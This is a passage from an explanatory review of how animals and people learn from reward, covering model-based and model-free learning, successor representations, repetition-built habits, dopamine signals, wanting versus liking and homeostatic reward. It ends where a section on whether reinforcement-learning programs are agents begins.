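Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn raised a broader objection in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (2020). They argue that researchers have been too confident in matching model-based and model-free algorithms to two systems in the mind. Learning and choosing involve many processes, including attention, working memory and deciding which features of a situation matter. Both kinds of learning depend on some of these, so researchers can't tell from a low model-based score which process was responsible.

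A person may fail to plan because they don't know the paths, or because they know them but don't use them. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, tracked people's computer-mouse movements during learning tasks and found that some people's movements showed knowledge of the structure that their choices did not.

Such people may have decided that planning was not worth the extra time and mental resources it always requires (Kool, 2018). In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust how much they plan, and conclude that people do adjust it to the demands of the environment. A person's score may therefore measure willingness to plan in a particular task as well as ability.

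Daw, Niv and Dayan had already described the strict separation of model-based and model-free control as a simplification. A chess player, for instance, might combine the two by working out the next few moves and then relying on a stored impression of how good the resulting position is. Daw and his colleagues think the essentials of their theory would still hold in such cases. They are probably right, because the brain could still compare the uncertainty of a stored value with the time and effort of searching further. But it would then make little sense to label a whole decision model-based or model-free.

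If goal-directed control is the same as model-based learning, and habit the same as model-free learning, people who look model-based in the two-step task should be sensitive to devaluation, and people who look model-free should form habits. Gillan and colleagues tested this in 2015 by giving the same people a two-step task and a devaluation test. Model-based learning predicted sensitivity to devaluation, but model-free learning did not predict habits. Individual differences therefore provide some support for equating goal-directed control with model-based learning, and less for equating habit with model-free learning.

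### Storing where actions lead

Even the link between devaluation and model-based learning leaves room for a learner that uses the successor representation, the set of stored predictions that might also explain dopamine's response to a new flavour. For predictions about places, *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives this formula for value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

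Here M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward at s′, and Σ adds over all places s′. For a rat at a lever that always leads to food, M and R are both 1 (again ignoring discounting), so the value of pressing is 1. When the food becomes disgusting, R falls to 0 and so does the value of pressing, so the rat stops at once, as a model-based rat would.

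The difference is that this rat has stored only the result, that pressing the lever ends in food, and does not work through the steps in between. TD learning can teach such predictions, so it can produce choices that look model-based, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out.

The same learner can do the original two-step task. It would store 0.7 and 0.3 as the expected visits to X and Y after choosing A, and the reverse for B. Multiplying these by the rewards of 0 at X and 1 at Y gives 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the same values as planning. The task changes the rewards but not the chances of reaching X and Y, so the stored predictions stay accurate.

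To catch such a learner, an experimenter has to change the route. Carvalho and colleagues describe how Momennejad and colleagues did this in 2017. People first learned two sequences:

1 → 3 → 5, which paid $10

2 → 4 → 6, which paid $1

Participants preferred to start at 1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, beginning at 3 and 4. In one condition, the experimenters had swapped the rewards, so that 5 paid $1 and 6 paid $10. In the other, they had swapped the routes, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Both changes made 2 the better start, and the experimenters asked participants which start they now preferred.

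| Type of learner | Choice after rewards swap | Choice after routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Model-based | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |
| Successor representation | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

A learner with a successor representation still expects 1 to end at 5. When the rewards swap, it looks up the new reward at 5, finds $1, and prefers 2. When the routes swap, 5 still pays $10, so the learner continues to prefer 1. It will correct its outdated prediction for 1 only after starting from 1 again.

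People adjusted to both changes, but they did significantly better when the rewards had swapped and took longer to answer when the routes had. People using only a successor representation could not have adjusted to the new routes, and planning alone does not obviously explain the gap. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use both.

A second experiment tested whether people simply find new rewards easier to learn than new routes. People chose their way through the sequences, and then only the rewards changed. In one condition, the new best reward was in a place that people had learned to avoid. A planner would find it easily. A successor representation records where the learner usually goes, so it would contain few or no expected visits to that place, and a large reward there would hardly affect the value of the start. People did about as badly in this condition as when the routes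 changed, and worse than after an ordinary change of reward. The difficulty of learning new routes can't explain this result, because the routes stayed the same.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) examined how people acquire these predictions by analysing their reaction times as they learned sequences. A combination of a successor representation and a simpler prediction based on recent events best explained the reaction times. People also seemed to rely more on linking a place directly to others they had visited several steps earlier than on passing predictions back one step at a time.

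An animal that learned this way could meet both of Dolan and Dayan's conditions for goal-directed action. It would know that pressing brings food, and it would press only while it wanted the food. So an action can be goal-directed without step-by-step planning, and passing a devaluation test does not prove that an animal plans. Passing does show that the animal is not relying only on a stored value for pressing.

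The contingency test doesn't settle whether goal-directed control is model-based either. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that, on Tolman's view of action, an animal should respond both when an outcome loses its value and when an action stops producing it. A learner with a successor representation responds at once to the loss of value. It can also learn that the action has stopped producing the outcome, though more slowly, because the animal keeps pressing during a contingency test and can see that pressing no longer matters.

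A stronger test would resemble Momennejad's route change. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever that turns on a light, and the light is followed by sugar. The experimenter then removes the lever and presents the light without sugar. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, it has combined two facts it learned separately: the lever turns on the light, and the light no longer leads to sugar. It might have combined them while choosing, or earlier, by replaying the sequence at rest and updating a stored prediction. To distinguish these, the experimenter would also need to test the rat before it had time to rest. This test is stronger than making the sugar disgusting, which leaves the route from lever to sugar unchanged, so a rat could respond correctly using a prediction it had stored weeks before.

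## Does reward build habits?

The usual account is that reward builds habits, while knowledge of consequences produces goal-directed action. Thorndike's law of effect explains habits this way, as do Daw, Niv and Dayan, who attribute them to a model-free learner. But people whose choices look model-free in the two-step task don't seem especially prone to habits. Perhaps reward plays no part in forming habits, and an animal simply tends to repeat what it has often done.

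In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to Thorndike's law of exercise, which is about repetition alone.

### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, turned the idea into a model with two processes. A goal-directed process learns from reward which actions are worth taking. A habit process registers only what the animal does. A review of such models, Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, describes the habit rule, which amounts to

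H(a) ← H(a) + α(d − H(a))

Here H(a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in a given situation, d is 1 if the animal has just done a and 0 if it has done something else, and α is the learning rate. The rule for a stored value is almost the same, but has the reward r in place of d.

Suppose a rat presses a lever three times and gets food after the first and third presses. Both quantities start at 0, and α is 0.2.

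| Press | What follows | Habit strength | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Food | 0.488 | 0.328 |

The missing food lowers the stored value but does not affect the habit. If the rat also had a chain-pulling habit with a strength of 0.5, the three presses would reduce it to about 0.26, because each time the rat pressed instead of pulling the chain.

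The model explains why a habit survives devaluation, since nausea changes what the food is worth and habit strength never depended on that. A stored value explains the result too, so devaluation doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Omission training, in which an action that used to bring food now prevents it, is a more helpful test. A model-free learner should quickly give up the action, because each attempt produces a negative error, but Pauli and colleagues report that habits are more resilient than this. Under the repetition rule, every further attempt strengthens the habit, which weakens only when the animal does something else.

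The effect of reward schedules is harder to explain by repetition, since a rat that presses 30 times a minute repeats the action equally often on a ratio and an interval schedule. The difference has to come from the goal-directed process, which favors pressing less strongly on an interval schedule and so leaves more control to the habit. This explanation resembles Dickinson's, and *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* cites later results that contradict both, including an experiment on mice with two kinds of interval schedule. Both schedules relate the rate of pressing to the amount of food in the same way, so under either explanation they should have produced habits equally readily.

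### Separating repetition from reward

People and animals mostly repeat actions that are rewarded, so experimenters have to vary repetition and reward separately to learn which one builds habits. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with two new tasks in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. In one, how often people chose an option during training did not depend on the size of its reward. The other had no external reward at all. Options chosen more often in training produced stronger habits in the later test, and the results suggest that habits may form without external reward. However, the laboratory measures of habit did not agree with one another, and none was related to people's self-reported everyday habits. It is therefore unclear whether the tasks measure the same thing as a habit like brushing one's teeth.

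In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people pressed keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In some blocks the targets followed a hidden twelve-step sequence that repeated. Occasionally two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of earning a point and the other with a 20% chance. People chose the better target more often when it continued the sequence, and less often when the worse one did. Models that counted past repetitions fitted these choices better than models that learned only from reward. But the positions more likely to earn a point never changed, so the sequence and the rewards were not fully independent.

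The evidence from Legler and colleagues is weaker. Their 70 participants collected points by moving around a grid and could always follow a suggested route. They used it on 53.3% of trials in the first half and 55.2% in the second, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. The case for repetition rests mainly on a model comparison. Repetition also does not always remove sensitivity to outcomes. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that had trained for 66 sessions and still pressed less after devaluation.

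### How much human reward learning is reinforcement learning?

Anne Collins, who with Cockburn had criticised the division of the mind into two learning systems, has since questioned whether people use model-free learning much. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets covering 594 people. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Working memory holds a few things in mind briefly, so people can use it for two pictures but have difficulty with six. With more pictures, they should therefore rely more on some slower process.

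| Participants | Number | Most pictures at once |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the laboratory | 79 | 6 |
| People with schizophrenia (49) and a comparison group (36) | 85 | 6 |
| Adults with brain-wave recording | 40 | 6 |
| Adults in a brain scanner | 26 | 6 |
| People aged 8 to 30 | 300 | 5 |
| Adults who gained or lost points | 30 | 6 |
| Adults with unreliable feedback | 34 | 6 |

The important evidence comes from people's mistakes. Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who has tried one and seen "incorrect" should tend to avoid it, so their next mistake is more likely to be the other one. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they showed no such tendency in four of the five datasets that had reliable feedback and tested that many. In two datasets, when people made a mistake late in learning with many pictures, they had even made that same mistake more often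 than the other one.

Collins tried to explain this with models that combined working memory with a slower process. When the slower process was a model-free learner, the models predicted that people would still avoid their old mistakes, even if this learner ignored negative feedback completely. Working memory would still help somewhat with six pictures, so the slower process had to be pulling people back toward their mistakes. In the model that fitted best, pressing a key strengthened its link to the picture after "incorrect" as well as after "correct":

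H ← H + α(1 − H)

This is the repetition rule for the action just taken. Collins scored each model on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra adjustable settings. The model combining working memory and repetition scored best in all six datasets with reliable feedback. A similar version scored best in the seventh, where the right key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time.

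The repetition process can't learn on its own which option is better, and it performed at chance in simulations of a choice between two options. When a simple memory of recent rewards also guided choice, the simulated person chose the better option more often, so the repetition process came to favour that option, much as a model-free learner would. A researcher could easily confuse repetition with model-free learning in an ordinary two-choice task.

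Feedback still matters in the winning model, which allows a smaller learning rate after an error, so a correct response can strengthen a link more than an incorrect one does. A model that combined working memory, repetition and model-free learning also reproduced the pattern of mistakes. It scored worse overall, but Collins accepts that the results do not rule it out and that model-free learning might show up more clearly in other tasks.

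Other recent work casts doubt on the idea that people choose using slowly learned values. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combined neural networks with simpler parts and found that successful models needed flexible memory of past events, beyond a running estimate of reward for each option. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that people's learning about an option they had just chosen was best described as replacing its old value with the latest reward. These findings suggest that reward is important to human choice through its effect on memory, but they are not direct evidence that repetition builds habits.

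### A dopamine signal for movement

If the brain learns by repetition, it might have a teaching signal that does not depend on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report such a signal in the tail (rear) of the mouse striatum in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. In their task, a mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went to a port on the left or right. The correct port gave water.

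Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to the water, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to the water. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted it:

A(s) ← A(s) + ε(a − A(s))

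A(s) is the strength with which situation s predicts an action, a is 1 when the mouse takes that action, and ε is a learning rate. If a low tone predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2, turning left produces an error of 0.8. After practice raises the strength to 0.9, the same turn produces an error of 0.1, regardless of how much water the mouse receives.

The recordings fit this account well. The signal shrank as mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved did not explain the decline. The signal grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a practised turn after an unfamiliar cue. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on the signal.

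To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice heard tones that called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured that opposite side. The stimulation had no effect on choice in the trial when it was delivered, so it was not directly causing the turns. It also did not seem rewarding, since mice did not prefer a place where they received it, and stimulating them when they reached the side port did not change their choices. Destroying the dopamine supply to the tail before training made mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy.

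The tail also became more important with practice. Silencing its output neurons had no significant effect early in training, but increasingly disrupted choices once mice were right more than about 65% of the time. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master it, and one with both learned fastest. Reward first made the correct choice more common, and repetition then made it stable. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* had earlier proposed a similar arrangement, in which the habit system uses an action error to learn to copy the goal-directed system.

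Researchers disagree about what the tail signal represents. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior*, an earlier mouse study, attributes dopamine activity in the auditory part of the striatum to tones, although it too finds that the activity is not a reward prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues have good evidence against this for their own task, because the signal remained when they left out the sound, and sounds played at other times produced no significant response. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw this, and suggest that different dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the one in their task.

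Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the work, said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns* that the team had found a mechanism "that we think is responsible for habits". The experiments make that plausible but don't establish it, because the team did not test whether well-trained mice kept choosing the same port after water lost its value to them.

### The case for stored values

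*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, sets out the case that habits are stored values. A model-free learner, like a habitual animal, acts on past rewards instead of current goals, and it learns from its own actions. This view also explains why habits are usually useful, without requiring another process to choose good actions first.

Some evidence is hard to explain by repetition alone. In the two-step task, winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, whereas a pure repetition rule would strengthen the choice just as much after a loss. Planning with a wrong model of the task probably explains only part of that effect. Rats need the dorsolateral striatum to develop habits, and Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses to reward at the rear of that region, just in front of the tail. Movement-related dopamine is also prominent in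 the dorsolateral striatum, so Faure's rats, which lost most of their dopamine there, could have lost either signal.

Pauli and colleagues propose a compromise in which reward and repetition both strengthen habits. Reward would matter most early on, because the prediction error would disappear once the animal fully expected the reward, but each repetition would continue to strengthen the habit. This seems the most likely answer on present evidence. Repetition affects choice even when reward does not favour the repeated action, but no experiment has shown that reward contributes nothing. A better test would train an animal to press two levers equally often, with one delivering twice as much food, and then devalue the food. If habits are stored values, the habit should be stronger for the lever that delivered more food. Repetition alone would make the two habits equally strong.

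### If repetition is enough

If the rival view is right, a dog runs to the kitchen out of habit because it has run there many times. Cheese mattered because it initially gave the dog a reason to run. Reward would then mainly shape goal-directed behavior, by teaching the animal which actions are worth taking, and habits would form as the animal repeated those actions. This reverses the usual account, in which reward produces habits and goals come from somewhere else.

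But a process that learns from reward need not have goals. In the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, the other process is a model-based planner, which can take account of an action's outcome. Greenstreet and colleagues also describe their reward-taught process as goal-directed, but in their simulations one part of it predicts reward and another strengthens whichever action led to more reward than expected. Neither part stores the fact that turning left brings water, so this learner would not meet Dolan and Dayan's conditions for goal-directed action at any stage of training.

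Real mice may do better than the simulation. Researchers could find out by running a devaluation test early in training, before the tail becomes important.

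## Where do an animal's goals come from?

A devaluation test can show that a rat works for sucrose, but not why the rat wants sucrose. One possibility is that animals want their own dopamine signal, and food matters only because it triggers that signal. In that case reinforcement would supply the goal as well as the learning. The alternative is that animals want food, water and salt, and dopamine helps them learn how to get these things.

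### Working for a signal in the brain

The best-known evidence that animals seek the signal began with a surgical error. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the psychologist James Olds aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but placed it much too far forward. He noticed that if he switched on the current whenever the rat was in one corner of a table, the rat kept going back there. When he chose a different spot, the rat went back to that one instead. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a bar, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

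*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats stepped on an inactive pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. If the pedal delivered current to a suitable part of the brain, they stepped on it at least 200 times an hour, and 5,000 to 7,000 times an hour with the best electrode positions. One rat kept up a rate of more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

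To test whether the rats were seeking the current or only pressing the pedal from some compulsion in a small box, Olds made hungry rats run a maze to reach it. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took more than 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. They endured more pain for the current than rats unfed for 24 hours endured for food.

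This makes a simple compulsion unlikely, but a model-free learner would also run faster each day as its stored values rose. It is also unclear how much these rats' behavior depended on dopamine, because the current excited cells of any type up to half a millimetre or more from the electrode. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, a more recent paper, argues that brain stimulation can be rewarding without acting through dopamine neurons.

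Researchers can use light to stimulate dopamine neurons selectively. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice quickly learned to press a lever that activated these neurons, and three mice changed levers when the experimenters switched which one worked. But the laser flashed 50 times a second, whereas dopamine neurons usually fire 10 to 20 times a second to signal a prediction error.

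Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, let rats press one lever for sucrose and another for one second of stimulation. The stimulation was 20 flashes a second for six rats and 50 for five others. When every press earned a reward, both groups pressed for the stimulation. When only one press in five or ten did, the 20-flash group made little effort for stimulation but kept working for sucrose. The 50-flash group worked about as hard for stimulation as for sucrose.

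The rats had also learned that one sound signalled sucrose and another signalled stimulation. In a test without rewards, the sucrose sound made both groups press the sucrose lever more. The stimulation sound made only the 50-flash group press the stimulation lever more, so those rats apparently expected stimulation in particular, much as they might expect a food. Yet in nine other rats, the weaker stimulation unblocked learning about a sound that came before food. A burst can therefore work as a teaching signal even when rats won't make much effort to get it.

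These groups were small. The weaker stimulation also released less dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than a food pellet did, so its effect may understate what a rat gets from eating. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* reports that rats responded much more vigorously for dopamine stimulation when it came with a sensory cue.

Even the strong stimulation shows only that a rat can work for a dopamine signal when an experimenter has connected one to a lever. It doesn't follow that a rat pressing for sucrose is seeking the signal. Devaluation experiments can't easily settle this, because a rat that worked for dopamine would also stop working for a food that no longer produced it.

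A better clue comes from *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, in which animals ate as much as they liked for 30 minutes. Afterwards they worked much less for food. Their dopamine response to a cue for food fell at once, but their dopamine response to the food itself did not change. If they had been working for the dopamine burst that food produces, they would have had no reason to work less. The evidence is indirect, because the experimenters measured dopamine in a task where the food came without work.

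Rats can also choose between outcomes when their dopamine neurons are less active than usual. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different reward, and the experimenters then devalued one reward. The rats pressed the lever for that reward less, and inhibiting dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area did not significantly change this effect.

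### Finding out what a food is worth

Even if rats want the food itself, they have to learn how good it is by tasting it. Rats that are no longer hungry often keep pressing for pellets until they have tasted some in that state, and rats that have become ill after eating a food may keep working for it until they taste it again. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine use the term "incentive learning" for what the rat learns from this tasting. On their account, a rat decides whether to press based on its memory of how good the food was, and it discovers that illness or a full stomach has changed the taste only when it eats some.

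The rat can do this tasting with no lever present. When the lever returns, the rat presses less because it combines what it already knew, that the lever brings pellets, with what it has just learned about pellets. It learned the worth of the outcome separately from the action. The two are also separate in Daw, Niv and Dayan's rival explanation, in which tasting only makes the rat more certain. Many devaluation experiments include this lesson, though it is easy to miss. For example, if a rat becomes ill after eating the same pellets on several days, then from the second day on it is tasting a food it has begun to dislike.

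*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) suggests another reason why an animal might need to taste the food. After long training, its expectation may become vague. An animal that used to expect watermelon may now expect only something juicy and pleasant, and an aversion to watermelon would not affect that expectation until the animal bit into some. If so, an animal that keeps working for a food it has learned to dislike may not be acting out of habit.

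### Wanting and liking

Through incentive learning, an animal's desire for a reward comes to depend on the pleasure it remembers. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that desire and pleasure can occur separately. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they reviewed the evidence and studied what capacity for reward remains after dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards, and the cues that predict them, attractive, but is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about it.

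They call this attraction "wanting", or incentive salience. "Liking" is the pleasure of consuming the reward. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste and gape when they dislike it, so researchers can measure liking without making the animal work for anything. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson explain that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need it. In their theory of addiction, drugs can greatly increase wanting without a matching increase in liking. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third component that researchers can separate from both.

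The 1998 conclusion about learning now looks too strong, because bursts of dopamine can make rats learn about a blocked cue. But the distinction between wanting and liking does not depend on that conclusion. Given that distinction, a rat that stimulates its own brain by pressing a pedal thousands of times an hour may strongly want to press it but get little pleasure from doing so.

This kind of wanting also does not amount to having a goal, because a cue can attract an animal that does not believe its action will achieve anything.

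### When a cue for disgusting salt became attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive even if an animal had learned only bad things about it. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats find it disgusting. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Nothing the rats did affected the squirts.

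After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their behavior towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing.

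The rats did not get the salt water again until later that day, and this time they mostly showed signs of liking it. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

A TD learner that stores only values could not have approached the lever as the rats did. Suppose each squirt is worth −1. After 50 pairings the lever's stored value is close to −1, and it can rise only after a better experience with the lever, which the rats had not had when they first approached it. Making the rat more excitable wouldn't help, because multiplying −1 by any positive number still gives a negative value.

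*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes a formula in which the body's current state adjusts the value learned earlier. In the version Robinson and Berridge use, this state adds an amount to the learned value. If that amount is 1.5, the lever's value rises at once from −1 to 0.5. But if the brain added 1.5 to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. The brain must have had some record that only this lever predicted a salty taste.

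Dayan and Berridge therefore call the rats' response model-based. That is reasonable if it means that the rats predicted a particular taste, but the rats need not have worked through a chain of consequences. A successor representation would be enough, because a rat could store how strongly the lever predicts salt and multiply that by salt's current value.

It is harder to explain why the rats came to value salt. Dayan and Berridge point out that the rats had only unpleasant memories of the taste, so recalling past experience would have kept them away. Their brains must have computed from the shortage of sodium that the taste would now be good. The rats learned which lever went with salt, but the value of salt to an animal that lacks it seems to be innate.

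The experiment does not show goal-directed action, because nibbling the lever had never brought salt and the rats had no reason to think it would. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier work in which rats that needed salt for the first time did not act to earn it until they had tasted it while they needed it. A cue's attraction may therefore change immediately, even when the value that guides chosen actions changes only after incentive learning.

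In other experiments, rats short of salt immediately pressed more on a lever that had earned them salt, as the once-thirsty rats did in the latent-learning experiment. Robinson and Berridge note that such a lever is also a cue for salt. If the rats pressed it because the cue attracted them, latent learning about levers is weaker evidence of goals than it first appears.

### Reward as a return to balance

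The body's needs also affect the dopamine signal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of dopamine neurons in rats normally fell below baseline when the rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those previously seen with sucrose. If the signal is a prediction error, the need for sodium helps set the reward, r, used to calculate it.

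Standard reinforcement learning has no account of this, because whoever builds the model decides what counts as reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory that tries to supply one. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps things like temperature and sodium near a level that suits it, called the set point. In the theory, drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

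r = d(H) − d(H + K)

Here H is the current state of the body, K is what the outcome adds to it, and d is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for sodium is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 3.

| Sodium before | Sodium after | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The same salt is a reward for the first animal and a punishment for the others. Needs can also interact. If an animal is 3 units short of sodium and has enough water, salt reduces the distance from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If the animal is also 4 units short of water, and distance is measured in a straight line, the same salt reduces the distance from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to 4, for a reward of only 1.

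If later rewards are discounted, an animal that maximizes this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. An observer could describe the animal as seeking either reward or balance, and both descriptions would predict the same behavior.

The theory does not by itself explain the salt lever. Yoshida and colleagues note that most earlier studies used a model-free learner, which adjusts its stored values after each outcome. Such a learner would find salt rewarding as soon as it tasted some in the new state, but until then it would have no good value stored for the lever. To approach the lever at once, the learner would also need to predict that the lever brings salt and that salt would reduce the shortage. The theory also takes the set point from the animal's physiology. If the theory is broadly right, an animal uses reward learning to find ways to meet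 needs it already had.

### Spoiling the memory of a reward

How much an animal values a food can also change while the food is absent and the animal's bodily needs stay the same. In *Devaluing memories of reward*, Fry, Russell and colleagues (2025) played mice a sound before giving them sugar water, 16 times. Later the mice heard the sound without the sugar and received an injection that made them ill. When they next got sugar water, they drank less than mice given a harmless injection, and the pattern of their licking suggested that they enjoyed it less. The sugar itself had never made them ill, so the sound had apparently reminded them of its taste, and they had connected that memory with the illness.

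Dopamine neurons seem to take part in this learning. When experimenters inhibited these neurons while pairing the sound with illness, the mice later drank more sugar water than mice whose neurons had worked normally. Stimulating the neurons with light while the sound played made mice drink less, and their licking suggested that they also enjoyed the sugar water less. After 64 pairings of sound and sugar, pairing the sound with illness normally no longer puts mice off sugar water, but stimulating the neurons restored the effect.

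This would be odd if dopamine simply made whatever the animal was thinking of seem better. Fry and colleagues explain it with a successor representation, in which dopamine signals errors in predicting sensory features as well as reward, so that stimulation strengthens the link between the remembered taste and illness. Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with Berridge and Robinson's view that liking does not depend on dopamine. The researchers labelled cells in the ventral tegmental area that were active when the sound was paired with illness. Most were dopamine neurons. When the researchers reactivated these cells as the mice later drank sugar water, the mice drank less, and their licking suggested that they enjoyed it less. Fry and colleagues think that reactivating the cells brought back the memory of sugar, which was now linked to illness. If so, dopamine may have affected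 liking only indirectly, through what the mice remembered.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The inhibited mice did not differ significantly in licking from mice that had never been ill, but the difference was fairly close to significance (p = 0.09), so inhibition may have removed only part of the effect. In this type of mouse, researchers may also alter some cells that do not make dopamine. Animals can also devalue a memory in other ways. *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories* reports that giving fruit flies sugar again after training weakened their memory of the sugar reward, even when researchers blocked the output of the relevant dopamine neurons.

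### When the goal comes first

In the cases so far, a need or an experience makes something rewarding, and the animal then pursues it. People can also adopt a goal first and then learn from whatever counts as reaching it.

In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked people to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned "+1". In others, people first saw two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the correct key made the goal image appear. People learned from these images, although the images had never led to food, money or anything else the participants wanted.

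But people learned less well from goal images than from points, even when the same image was the goal for a whole block. Among the 54 people in the first experiment, accuracy fell as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial. In a second experiment, 51 people saw simple coloured shapes. In some blocks a single feature, such as being purple, identified every goal, while in others people had to combine colour, shape and filling. They learned the keys better in the single-feature blocks, although goals appeared equally often in both. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people at first hold the goal in working memory, and with practice reduce it to a simple rule that leaves more memory free for learning the keys.

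The goal image may not have become rewarding in the way food is. People could have read it as a message that they had pressed the right key, and then remembered the key. In Collins's own analysis of similar tasks, working memory and repetition explained most of the learning, which makes this more plausible. The participants presumably wanted to do well before they saw any images. The instructions gave them a new way to satisfy that wish, but probably not a new basic desire.

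Goals may also affect learning at an earlier stage, by determining which situations an animal treats as the same. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that the states a learner distinguishes depend on its goal. For example, a hungry rat can treat two paths as the same if they are equally likely to lead to food, but it may need to distinguish them when it is thirsty.

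Amir and colleagues offer a theory and a review but no new experiments. If they are right, their theory would complicate the dispute over dopamine, in which TD models succeeded or failed depending on which states researchers assumed. A mouse might divide the same box into different states when it is thirsty than when it is short of salt, so a model that fits its dopamine signals in one condition could fail in the other.

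## Does learning by reinforcement make a system an agent?

Animals already have needs when they start learning from reward. A program usually has none, so any goals it has must come from its designers or its training. Machine-learning researchers call every program that learns by reinforcement an "agent", but calling it that doesn't show that it acts in pursuit of a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that the name is correct for these programs but not for those trained by being shown correct answers, the other common method.

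### Learning to use the effects of one's outputs

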